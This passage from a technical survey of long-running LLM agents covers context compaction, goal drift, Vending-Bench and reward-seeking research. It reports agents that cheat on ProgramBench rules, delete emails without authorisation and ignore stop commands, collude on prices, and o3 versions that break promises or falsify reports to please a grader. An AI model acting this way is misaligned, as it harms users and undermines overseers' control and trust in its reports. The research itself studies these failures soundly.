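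In this design, the log and whatever the agent has changed in the outside world make the resumed work a continuation of the earlier work. After a crash, the scaffold is a new process, perhaps on a different machine, and the sandbox may be new too. The model's weights are the same for every customer and contain nothing about this run. The log identifies the run only in a weak sense, because anyone can copy it. If two scaffolds start from copies of the same log, neither is more the original run than the other, so the log does not give the agent the single continuing identity that Perrier and Bennett ask for.

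If a scaffold crashes after running a command but before recording the result, the resumed agent may run the command again. Rerunning a test is harmless, but sending an email or making a payment twice is not.

### Timers, messages and hooks

An agent that seems to be always on is idle most of the time. Something outside the model has to start each burst of activity. This can be an ordinary program that starts the scaffold at a set time or when a message arrives. The scaffold loads the stored notes or log, adds the new event to the context and calls the model. The reason-act-observe loop then runs until the model stops issuing tool calls. The scaffold saves the state, and the model doesn't run again until the next event.

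MemGPT already worked like this in 2023. Anthropic's wake function would suit the same purpose, since restarting a run after a crash takes the same steps as restarting it after a weekend pause.

For coding agents, the end of one session often triggers the next. Prabaker and Wilson describe two versions of the "Ralph Wiggum" technique, which Geoffrey Huntley introduced in July 2025. In one, a script repeatedly launches the agent with a prompt and an empty context, and the agent works on one task from a plan in each session. In the other, a plugin for Claude Code keeps a single session going with compaction. When the model tries to stop, code called a stop hook sends it back to the task. The run ends when the model declares the work complete in an agreed form or reaches a maximum number of rounds.

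### How short a summary can be

Tirmazi and colleagues asked how much text a summary needs to contain. They compared compaction with a standard computer science problem in which Alice has some data and can send Bob only one message. Bob then receives a question about the data and must answer it using only the message. The one-way communication complexity of the problem is the length of the shortest message that keeps Bob's error rate at or below a chosen level ε.

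Their theorem states that the smallest adequate summary has exactly this length:

minimum summary size at error ε = one-way communication complexity at error ε

The proof is short because the two problems have the same structure. The step that writes the summary corresponds to Alice, and the later call that relies on it corresponds to Bob. In both problems, the message is final before the question arrives.

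Suppose an agent has listed the N outside packages that a program depends on, each identified by m bits. After compaction, the user may ask whether any of them appear on a list of packages with known security flaws. The list could name any package, so the summary has to determine exactly which packages the program uses, which takes at least

log₂ C(2ᵐ, N) ≥ N(m − log₂ N) bits

where C(2ᵐ, N) is the number of ways to choose N packages from all possible ones. With 1,000 packages and 64 bits for each, the minimum is about 54,000 bits, compared with 64,000 for the complete list. No summary can be much shorter than the list itself, however good the model is. But if the agent had known the user's list beforehand, a single bit for "yes" or "no" would have been enough. Most of the difficulty comes from not knowing what a later step will need.

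The theorem applies only to information that has to be in the summary. An agent that saves the list in a file needs to keep little more than the file's name in its summary.

Real summaries can be far worse than the theoretical best. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items in a context, had Anthropic's compaction service shorten it, and told the service that they would use the result only to check whether particular items had been present. Answers based on the summary were little better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for such checks, made far fewer errors at the same size. A control experiment showed that the errors came from information lost in compaction. Few agents have to memorise 15,000 items, but the result shows that a clear instruction about what to preserve may not be enough.

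### Learning when to compact and what to keep

A threshold triggers compaction regardless of what the agent is doing. In one example from Li and colleagues, a search agent had to establish four facts before it could name a mushroom. A scaffold that compacted the context at fixed intervals erased facts the agent had already verified, and the agent guessed wrong.

The SelfCompact system involves no training. At regular intervals, the scaffold prompts the model to decide whether to compact, based on a short list of conditions. The model should compact when it has finished a subtask or is converging on an answer, and wait when it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. It must support its decision with quotations from the transcript. Without these conditions, some models compacted at bad moments and others hardly ever did.

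On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights scored 41.4% when the scaffold compacted every 16,000 tokens and 45.5% with SelfCompact, using a similar number of tokens. With fixed intervals, the answer changed from wrong to right after compaction 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times. So even compaction that helps on average can do a lot of damage. Li and colleagues estimate that skipping compaction whenever the current answer was right would have raised the score to 52.9%, though no real agent has that information.

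Developers can also train a model to write better summaries. Rewarding it for completing a task gives little information about any one summary, because a task may include several compactions and a hundred later actions. In *RECAP*, Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026) added a more direct signal, based on the idea that a good summary leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. The paper is unrelated to the 2025 cooking-task study of the same name.

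Let h be the full history, h̃ the compacted one, and s everything the agent has written and observed since the compaction. For each new token, the trainer compares the model's probabilities under the two histories and adds up the differences:

D = Σ KL( π(· | h̃, s) ‖ π(· | h, s) )

KL is the measure of difference between two sets of probabilities that SCoRe also used. Training uses D in two ways. It rewards summaries that lead to a small D, and it trains the actions after a compaction to resemble those the model would have taken with the full history. For a token a, the second signal is

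A = log [ π(a | h, s) / π(a | h̃, s) ]

This is positive if the full history makes the token more likely than the summary does, and training then makes that token more probable. The reward for completing the task still applies.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights. In the runs with compaction, the context held up to 32,000 tokens and the scaffold could compact it up to three times. BrowseComp-Plus is a set of research questions that require searching a collection of documents. Each percentage is the average of four evaluation runs.

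| Training | Context window | BrowseComp-Plus (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32,000, with compaction | 40.7 | 45.8 |
| Task reward only | 32,000, with compaction | 58.2 | 46.8 |
| RECAP | 32,000, with compaction | 62.8 | 51.1 |
| Task reward only | 128,000, no compaction | 63.8 | 55.5 |

RECAP recovered most of the performance lost to the smaller window on BrowseComp-Plus and about half of the loss on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench gain is more reliable because it covers 500 tasks and the results varied little between evaluations. BrowseComp-Plus had only 150 test questions, so 4.6 points is about seven questions.

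To improve, the model apparently had to learn to work from a summary as well as to write one. Adding only the reward for good summaries lowered the BrowseComp-Plus score from 58.2% to 56.7%, while adding only the training of later actions raised it to 60.3%. The method treats the full-history agent as the standard, so it could preserve that agent's mistakes. The task reward discourages these mistakes only when they affect the outcome.

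### A decision lost in compaction

Woolford and Suzuki tested directly whether an agent carries on as it would have without compaction. They found their case among coding sessions generated for another purpose. The agent, an open model called Qwen3.8-27B, ran in a scaffold called Pi. Another model played the user, who complained that text copied from Pi's screen with the mouse contained stray line breaks and spaces. The user wanted an ordinary extension that fixed one case of this, and an account of what an extension could not do.

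The agent found that an extension can access the object that runs Pi's terminal interface and replace its copy function with one that cleans the text. It decided to do this but stated the decision only in its reasoning. The first compaction came before it had written any of the extension, and the new context did not contain the decision. The agent then built a workaround and told the user, wrongly, that nothing could intercept the mouse selection.

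Woolford and Suzuki saved the session as it was just before that compaction, including the project files and the terminal's history. They then continued it many times from the same point and changed only the compaction method. They compared three methods:

- **Pi's default** has the model write a summary under fixed headings. The model does not receive its old reasoning when it writes the summary, and the agent cannot look up the earlier history.
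- **pi-vcc** follows fixed rules without calling a model. It keeps the user's request in shortened form, the names of files and the most recent stretch of work, and it provides a search tool for earlier entries.
- **transparent-compact-pi (TC)**, which Woolford designed, also follows fixed rules. It keeps every user message and all of the agent's visible text word for word, with a short entry for each tool call. It removes tool results and reasoning, tells the agent what is missing, and provides a tool that searches the complete session, including the reasoning.

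A run counted as keeping its direction if the agent committed an extension that changed Pi's own mouse copying. Each run ended when the agent handed control back to the user, or after 90 minutes at most. Three separate instances of Claude Opus scored the code without being told which method had produced it, and they agreed on every run in the main comparison. Woolford and Suzuki registered their hypotheses and tests in advance.

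They also ran the session without compaction, in a 524,288-token window, and tested two reduced versions of TC, one without the guidance about what was missing and one that could not retrieve old reasoning. Finally, they had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra continue the Qwen session.

| Model after the fork | Treatment of the history | Runs that kept the direction | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | No compaction | 15 of 15 | 100 |
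| Qwen3.8-27B | TC | 24 of 35 | 69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | TC without guidance | 20 of 35 | 57 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | TC without old reasoning | 40 of 70 | 57 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Pi's default summary | 13 of 35 | 37 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | pi-vcc | 12 of 35 | 34 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | TC without old reasoning | 14 of 20 | 70 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Pi's default summary | 0 of 20 | 0 |

The 15 uncompacted runs show that the agent was not simply prone to changing its mind. In six of them, it raised the doubts that ended most of the failed runs, such as that a replacement copy function would be fragile, but each time it decided to keep its plan. After compaction, the agent could easily arrive at the same doubts again by reading Pi's code, but it no longer had the reasoning that had answered them. In all the versions with compaction, the agent most often changed direction because it believed that an extension could not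 alter Pi's copying.

Woolford and Suzuki conclude that a decision can survive compaction in two ways. One is by being stated explicitly, and here the statement was only in the old reasoning. In six TC runs, the agent asked about its earlier design and got the plan back. In five of them, it took up the plan at once and kept the direction. In the sixth, it asked only after committing to another approach.

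The other way is through the messages and commands that followed from the decision. Soon after first considering the idea, the agent had written in its visible text that it would check how extensions connect to the terminal interface. TC preserved that sentence. In 28 of the 70 runs without access to old reasoning, the agent later quoted or paraphrased it. The agent kept the direction in 21 of those 28 runs (75%), compared with 19 of the other 42 (45%). It seems to have inferred its plan from what it had been doing, much as an outside observer might.

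These traces may have affected how the agent interpreted the code. The agent kept the direction in 65 of the 76 runs where it mentioned the plan before rereading the file that handles copying, and in 38 of the 86 runs where it read the file without mentioning the plan first. This is a correlation, and the runs where the agent mentioned the plan early may have been going better for other reasons.

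Pi's default summaries omitted the decision, and 26 of the 35 that Qwen wrote also stated flatly that an extension could not change the copying. Some agents later treated this claim as something they had confirmed themselves. In the Qwen runs, though, a negative summary did not clearly predict failure. With GPT-6.1 Terra, all 20 summaries described the work as a finished investigation that had found no way to make the change, and every run lost the plan.

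It is unclear whether TC's guidance helped the agent succeed. Four fewer of the 35 runs succeeded without it, which could easily be chance, and the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The guidance did change what the agent looked up. When the agent had it, 8 of 37 searches were about the design or earlier decisions, compared with none of 37 when it didn't, although the same tool could have returned that information.

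These results come from a single session, which Woolford and Suzuki picked because the agent had lost its direction in a run that used pi-vcc. The fixed rules of pi-vcc produce nearly the same text every time, so its low rate may be partly due to this selection. This caveat does not apply to Pi's default summary, which did almost as badly. A changed direction is also not always worse, since a separate command for copying clean text is a reasonable design.

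Compaction can also lose part of the user's request. In a pilot with GPT-6.1 Terra, pi-vcc truncated the request without marking the cut, and in five of ten runs the agent stopped to ask the user to finish the message.

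## Whether the goal survives a long run (from 2025)

In most agents, the goal is text that a user or developer writes once, in the system prompt or the first message, and that the scaffold resends with every call. Everything added to the context since then also influences the model and can weaken the goal's influence. A 200-token request makes up 10% of a 2,000-token context, but only 0.2% of a 100,000-token context.

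An agent can stray from its goal while the text of the goal is still in its context, which researchers have measured since 2025 as goal drift. The text can also disappear from the context, usually when the scaffold replaces the transcript with a summary. A more forceful instruction may prevent drift, but it doesn't help if the summary omits the instruction.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

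Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents run a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave each agent one goal, either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step represented three months, and at each one the agent received news and share prices and could trade shares. Every stock served only one of the goals, so each purchase showed which goal the agent was following.

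The experimenters then added pressure towards the other goal, using messages that didn't tell the agent to change its goal. An agent assigned to cut emissions might read that rival funds were doing better, or receive an email from a pension fund that needed higher returns. Once it began to drift, it received news articles praising its strategy.

The drift score compares a run under pressure with a baseline run without it:

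drift = max(0, φ_baseline − φ_pressure)

Here φ is the share of the available money that the agent put into stocks that served its assigned goal. If the agent invested 80% of its money that way in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and the maximum is 1. Arike and colleagues averaged the scores over 20 runs.

They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for those told to make money. A stronger prompt, which described this as the agent's "one and only goal" with instructions to completely ignore the other consideration, significantly reduced drift for every model and both goals.

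With the plain prompt and the profit goal, the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most, with scores above 0.9. Some of this drift may be a defensible reading of an unclear instruction. A fund manager whose investors write that they care about pollution has a reason to listen, and the plain prompt did not forbid it. Arike and colleagues noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm, which developers train models to value.

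### Returning from a detour

In another version, the system prompt told the agent to make money until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to its real goal of cutting emissions. Agents often have to pursue a temporary goal first like this. For example, an agent repairing a program may spend hours installing software before it can start, and has to remember that its task is the repair.

All the models drifted more after longer detours, even with the stronger prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held to its goal after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, and its drift score for purchases was zero in all 240 runs. But in the hardest condition, it sometimes failed to sell shares left over from the detour. The other models also did worse at selling than at buying, although the prompt explicitly told them to sell.

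Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for the drift. One was distance from the system prompt. To test it, they replaced the detour with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance explains little of it.

A follow-up experiment tested whether agents imitate their own earlier behaviour. It kept the user messages from the detour but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Agents with more of these strings in their context had higher drift scores, and the models most prone to drift in the original experiment tended to do worst, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies the nonsense can't call any tools, so it receives the maximum drift score. That score shows imitation but is weak evidence about the agent's goal.

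Finally, they swapped transcripts between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a detour that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued one from GPT-4o mini, it failed for the first time to invest properly in line with its goal. Most of these differences could also have been due to chance, but they suggested an experiment that other researchers later ran on newer models.

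### Drift inherited from another model

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading simulation with models from 2025. They changed the score so that an agent could recover from a mistake:

drift at step t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks serving the goal − money in the others) / total budget

An agent with 70% of its budget in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3. If it sells the wrong ones and reinvests in the right ones, its score returns to zero.

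Over 30 steps of pressure, only the older GPT-4o mini drifted beyond small fluctuations. The prompt was even more explicit than the strong one from 2025, so better models may not be the only reason the others didn't drift. Menon and colleagues then took a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted away from profit, and had each newer model continue it for ten more steps. The system prompt still contained the original goal.

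In a separate test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps. The experimenters then changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions, without announcing the change.

| Model | Continuing GPT-4o mini's run | Continuing its own run with a new goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Recovered consistently | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Often recognised the goal but pursued it poorly | Mostly switched |
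| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | Some drift | Consistently failed to switch |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Often recognised the goal but pursued it poorly | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | Adopted the drift | Switched |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | Consistently failed to switch |

A model that resists pressure from the start may therefore still follow a bad example in its context. This matters for any scaffold that passes a run from one model to another, such as from a cheap model to an expensive one. The new model also inherits the portfolio, so it has to undo earlier purchases as well as make better ones. After a 32-step detour written by GPT-4o mini, most models spent new money correctly but kept the old environmental stocks, and only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. In the pressure test, the new actions of Qwen3-235B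 and Gemini without reasoning generally increased the drift.

A model's ability to follow the system prompt over the user's messages seems partly separate from its ability to break with an earlier pattern, so a model with the first ability can still drift. Menon and colleagues tested the first ability by having a user message directly contradict the system prompt. The two GPT-5 models followed the system prompt every time, and Qwen3-235B came next, despite having inherited so much drift. Gemini usually followed the user, although it had switched goals easily when the system prompt changed.

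The takeover results under pressure depend on a single transcript from GPT-4o mini, and the effect was milder in another setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to treat insured patients before uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths put pressure on it to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to the assigned order and recovered after a takeover. Many people would prefer an agent that drifted in this case. A low drift score shows only that an agent kept to its assigned goal, which may be a bad one.

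### Running a vending machine for a year

The trading runs are short by the standards of current agents. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, an agent manages a simulated vending machine in runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each task is easy, but performance often got worse over time. Every model had runs that went off course, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. Some agents fell into loops unrelated to the business and rarely recovered.

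Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and the moment the context window filled up, so a larger window alone would probably not have prevented them. But the breakdowns are not necessarily goal drift, since an agent that forgets an order may still be trying to make money. *AutoVend* (2026), which reviews this and similar simulations of supermarkets and online shops, points out that final results give little information about why an agent succeeded or failed.

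The second version covers a full simulated year and adds complications such as hostile suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Its main score is the average balance from five runs per model. This average is a poor guide to reliability because it can be high even when one of the five runs collapsed.

In a competitive variant, agents run rival machines and can email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an August test with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in which the agents began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The agents were evidently still pursuing their goal of making money, but price fixing is illegal for real companies in many countries. An agent that keeps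 to its goal can still ignore limits that its owner would take for granted.

### What compaction does to the task and its rules

In the drift experiments, the goal stayed in the context throughout. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the scaffold keeps replacing the context with a summary. It measures separately whether the agent still does its task well and whether its summaries still contain the rules.

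Four models ran in the same scaffold, OpenCode, on three kinds of long task. In PaperBench, the agent writes code to reproduce a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, it trains a small language model to do better on a test.

The experimenters set the scaffold to compact the context at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five. At the highest, GPT-5.4 averaged two and Opus fewer than one. Both models have context windows of about a million tokens, and their scores hardly changed between thresholds. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. Its ProgramBench scores stayed flat,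 and the PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom filled enough of its context to need compaction.

Salle and colleagues used only a few tasks from each benchmark and ran each combination twice, so they could have missed moderate effects. For the two large-window models, the highest threshold was only 38% of the window. Scaffolds usually wait until a window is 90 to 95% full, and the experiment did not test that.

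No other method of compaction clearly beat having the model write its own summary. Saving the full history to a file for the agent to consult did not help, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on PaperBench. When the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, Opus was largely unaffected, but GPT-5.3-Codex fell by 0.20 to 0.18 and GPT-5.4 by 0.16 to 0.43. Removing old reasoning before the summary also lowered GPT-5.4's score by 0.16 but did not lower the other two models' scores, so a method that works with one model may fail with another.

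The rules held up much worse than the scores. ProgramBench forbids the agent from copying the original program, using the internet, or submitting work that is not its own. These three rules appear in the first user message, which OpenCode discards at compaction, so they survive only if the summary repeats them. When the scaffold requested a summary, it explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked each summary for the three rules.

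| Model | Rules missing from a summary, on average (of 3) | Summaries missing all three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0 |

On average across the models, the first summary in a run lacked 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The model writes each summary from the previous one, so a rule missing from one summary cannot reappear in later ones. Part of the increase is probably due to the changing mix of models. GPT-5.3-Codex went through far more compactions than Opus, so the figures for late summaries come mostly from models that lost more rules from the beginning.

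In these runs, agents began cheating before the first compaction, while the full rules were still in the context, so losing the rules doesn't explain why they started. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating could instead lead agents to drop the rules, because an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in its summary.

### Why rules disappear first

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection, in which people gave agents instructions along the way. A model extracted 269 constraints that still applied when the scaffold compacted the context, and a judge checked whether the next summary preserved them.

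| Kind of instruction | Lost in the next summary (%) |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2 |
| How to work, such as pausing for review between stages | 35.9 |
| What not to do or change | 36.8 |
| All kinds | 19 |

Summaries lost instructions about how to work and what to avoid roughly six times as often as they lost descriptions of the product. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue, which includes what to build but not, for example, the user's wish to approve each stage.

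The details a summary leaves out rarely lower a benchmark score, because an agent that has lost track of its work can reread its own files on disk. But those files don't contain rules given only in conversation, such as the ban on editing the test file. A benchmark that scores only the finished program will not detect the loss of such a rule. It would also have to check whether the agent followed the rule.

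A simple partial remedy is for the scaffold to carry the first message over word for word, so that the rules in it can't be lost. BabyAGI kept its objective in a similar way, by pasting it into every prompt. But users also give instructions halfway through a session, and those need to be preserved too.

### The inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue reported losing control of an agent, the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw, in her email account. Fortune (2026) describes Yue as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research". Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation with the agent.

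By Yue's account, she had asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she says the agent lost the instruction during compaction. It then began deleting emails. One command in the screenshot includes a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Yue told the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, but it continued. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was on.

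This is the user's explanation, and her posts don't include the summary that would confirm it, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* uses the word "reportedly". A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop, because she sent those messages later. The screenshot alone doesn't show whether the scaffold held them back until the agent finished its current series of commands or the model received them and carried on.

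Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could have this effect. Their agent ran on the open model gpt-oss-120b and had an inbox and tools for listing, reading and deleting emails. They instructed it to suggest deletions but not carry them out. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions.

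| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the user repeating the rule | 13 of 100 |

Only 25 of the 100 summaries still contained the rule. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it remained (8%). The 100 sessions combined 20 random starting points with five wordings of the message, so they are not fully independent, but the difference is large. The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible but doesn't prove what happened in her inbox.

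Repeating the rule did not completely solve the problem. In the session that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the summary omitted the rule and also restated the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions. Repeating the rule after such a summary does not correct the agent's description of the task.

### Storing the rules separately

Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 constraints into long chats, tool-using sessions and web research. On average, only 17% survived compaction. Differences between the studies may explain why this is so far below the 81% that Salle and colleagues found in real sessions. The lower average includes simple methods that preserved almost nothing, and most of the summaries came from smaller open models. The inserted constraints also often had little to do with the surrounding conversation, which may have made a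 summariser less likely to keep them.

Users can slightly improve the odds that an instruction survives summarization. Calling it an important constraint, or stating that it applied for the rest of the session, made most of the models that wrote summaries more likely to keep it. Placing it near the end of the context usually helped too, but neither wording nor placement was reliable at 100,000 tokens. More constraints survived in shorter contexts, with about 90% kept at 10,000 tokens in one of the three settings.

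Wang and colleagues had more success with a separate list. A small model with about 9 billion weights reads each user message and copies out any lasting constraint, and the scaffold adds the list after every summary. At least 90% of the constraints survived in all three settings. To measure obedience, they asked the agent to choose between two actions, one of which broke the rule. Agents chose correctly about 54% of the time without the list, hardly better than guessing, and 93 to 96% of the time with it.

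Selective reminders address the problem of remembering a rule in the middle of a task, which is harder than a forced choice between two answers. A list that only grows could also keep a rule after the user has lifted it. For an action as hard to undo as deleting emails, it would be safer for the scaffold to refuse the command until the user presses a button. The rule would then be part of the program, so a summary could not remove it.

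### The argument that readable goals are safer

An agent can lose a written goal, but keeping goals in writing may also have an advantage. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that agents built around language models are easier to align with human intentions than agents trained by reward alone. They meant systems such as Generative Agents, which keep their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences.

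Their argument concerns three well-known difficulties. First, designers struggle to write a reward that captures everything they want. Second, a system may learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In a standard example, which Højmark and colleagues also cite, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right, because the coin had always been at the right-hand end during training. Third, nobody can read a goal that exists only in a network's weights. A language agent seems to avoid all three, because people state its goal in words, the model already understands those words, and anyone can read the goal and the plans based on it.

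Much of the evidence supports a modest version of this argument. Changing the sentences often changes what the agent does, as stronger prompts did in the trading simulation. People can also read the sentences and find a fault before it causes harm, which they can't do with a goal stored only in weights. If Yue had read the summary before the agent acted on it, she could have seen whether her instruction was missing and put it back.

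The claim about safety is stronger, because it also requires the text to govern the agent's actions. Menon and colleagues found models that could identify the right goal but still did not pursue it effectively. The cheating on ProgramBench started while the rules were clearly visible to the agents. The argument also compares agents that read their goals with agents that acquire them through reward, but developers now use reward to train the models inside language agents too. This training may give a model aims that nobody wrote into the scaffold.

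### Aims that come from training

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for one such aim, a tendency to do whatever the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's output during training. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the context indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

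Such cases are hard to study with prompts, because a model may suspect a test and choose the answer that makes it look good. The experimenters, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks in which the grader prefers a feature f and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted and never how a model behaved, so there was no behaviour to imitate. The measure is

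gap = rate of f when the grader prefers it − rate of f when the other party prefers it

A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader. In most of the tests, f was a harmless programming style choice, such as which quotation marks to use.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The average gap in favour of the grader across 14 coding tests grew during training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The gap changed little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

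They also tested whether the agent would stay honest when honesty kept it from finishing its task. The agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then complete its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the agent broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task (%) | Believed the grader rewards honesty (%) |
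|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the agent could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar result. In the condition with the 87% rate, the model had also learned that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, but it still usually sided with the grader.

These are unfinished versions of one model, and the released o3 may behave differently after safety training. The experimenters supplied the beliefs about what the grader wanted, so the result does not show what o3 believed on its own. One check also raised doubts about the method, because a model deliberately trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly on three of four tests. The experimenters attribute this to weak training of that model. Still, the scaffold and the documents contained no instruction to put the grader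 first. That preference came from the model and grew during reinforcement learning.

Reading the model's reasoning would reveal some of this but probably not all. In tests designed to elicit the behaviour, two of the o3 versions wrote about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts, but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. The paper also cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned it.

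Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply, rightly, that a goal people can read and correct is still better than one they can't. They could also reply that safety training might remove much of the preference for the grader. That is uncertain, because a model that wants to please its grader will behave well in safety training whenever it correctly guesses what the grader rewards. In the promise test, the early and late versions received the same task and had to make the same promise, so someone reading only that text could not have told which version was more likely to break it.

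## Experiments that remove components (2026)

Most ablations remove only one component at a time, which can mislead when components overlap. Suppose the agent in the repository example has corrected the leap-year condition and written "rerun the test" in both its task list and its progress file. Removing either one does no harm because the reminder is still in the other. A researcher who ran both ablations would conclude that neither component matters, but an agent with neither might forget to rerun the test.

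Adding up the losses from removing each component separately can also overstate what the components contribute. If two components raise the score by 20 points together but not at all separately, removing either one lowers it by 20 points, and the two losses add up to 40. Reflexion's tests and written criticism may be such a pair, since neither raised the score without the other.

A full factorial design avoids both mistakes by testing every combination. With k components that can each be on or off, there are 2ᵏ combinations, so five components need 32 experiments. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of prompt wording, explains that researchers can use such a design to estimate both main effects and interaction effects. A main effect is the average influence of one factor. An interaction effect is the amount by which the joint influence of several factors differs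 from the sum of their separate ones. If v is the score of a combination, the interaction between components A and B is

I = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

### Dividing the score between components

The Shapley value condenses all these experiments into one number per component. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the components in every possible order and noting how much the score changes when component i joins. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes:

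φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of components, and S runs over all combinations of components that don't include i. The fraction is the share of orderings of the components in which exactly the members of S come before i.

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested two components, tools and an instruction to reflect, in an agent built on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. The agent answered HotpotQA questions with neither component, with each one alone and with both. Its answers were scored by F1, which measures their word overlap with the official answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent scored 0.047 with neither component, 0.284 with tools only, 0.050 with reflection only and 0.212 with both.

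| Order of adding | Change from tools | Change from reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, then reflection | +0.237 | −0.072 |
| Reflection, then tools | +0.162 | +0.003 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.1995 | −0.0345 |

The two Shapley values add up to 0.165, the total gain from adding both components. The interaction between the components is −0.075. Reflection's value of −0.0345 is an average of its effects on an agent without tools, where it made almost no difference, and on an agent with tools, where it did harm.

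### All 32 combinations of five components

Liu's complete experiment covers five components, each of them a block of text in the system prompt. These are the versions for HotpotQA:

| Component | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| Tools | Commands to search, look up a keyword and submit an answer |
| Planning | An instruction to work out what information is missing and how best to find it before each action |
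| Memory | An instruction to keep track of confirmed facts, past searches and gaps |
| Structured reasoning | Headings for the evidence, the gap in it, the reasoning and the next step |
| Reflection | Questions to answer after each result, such as whether the agent is closer to its goal |

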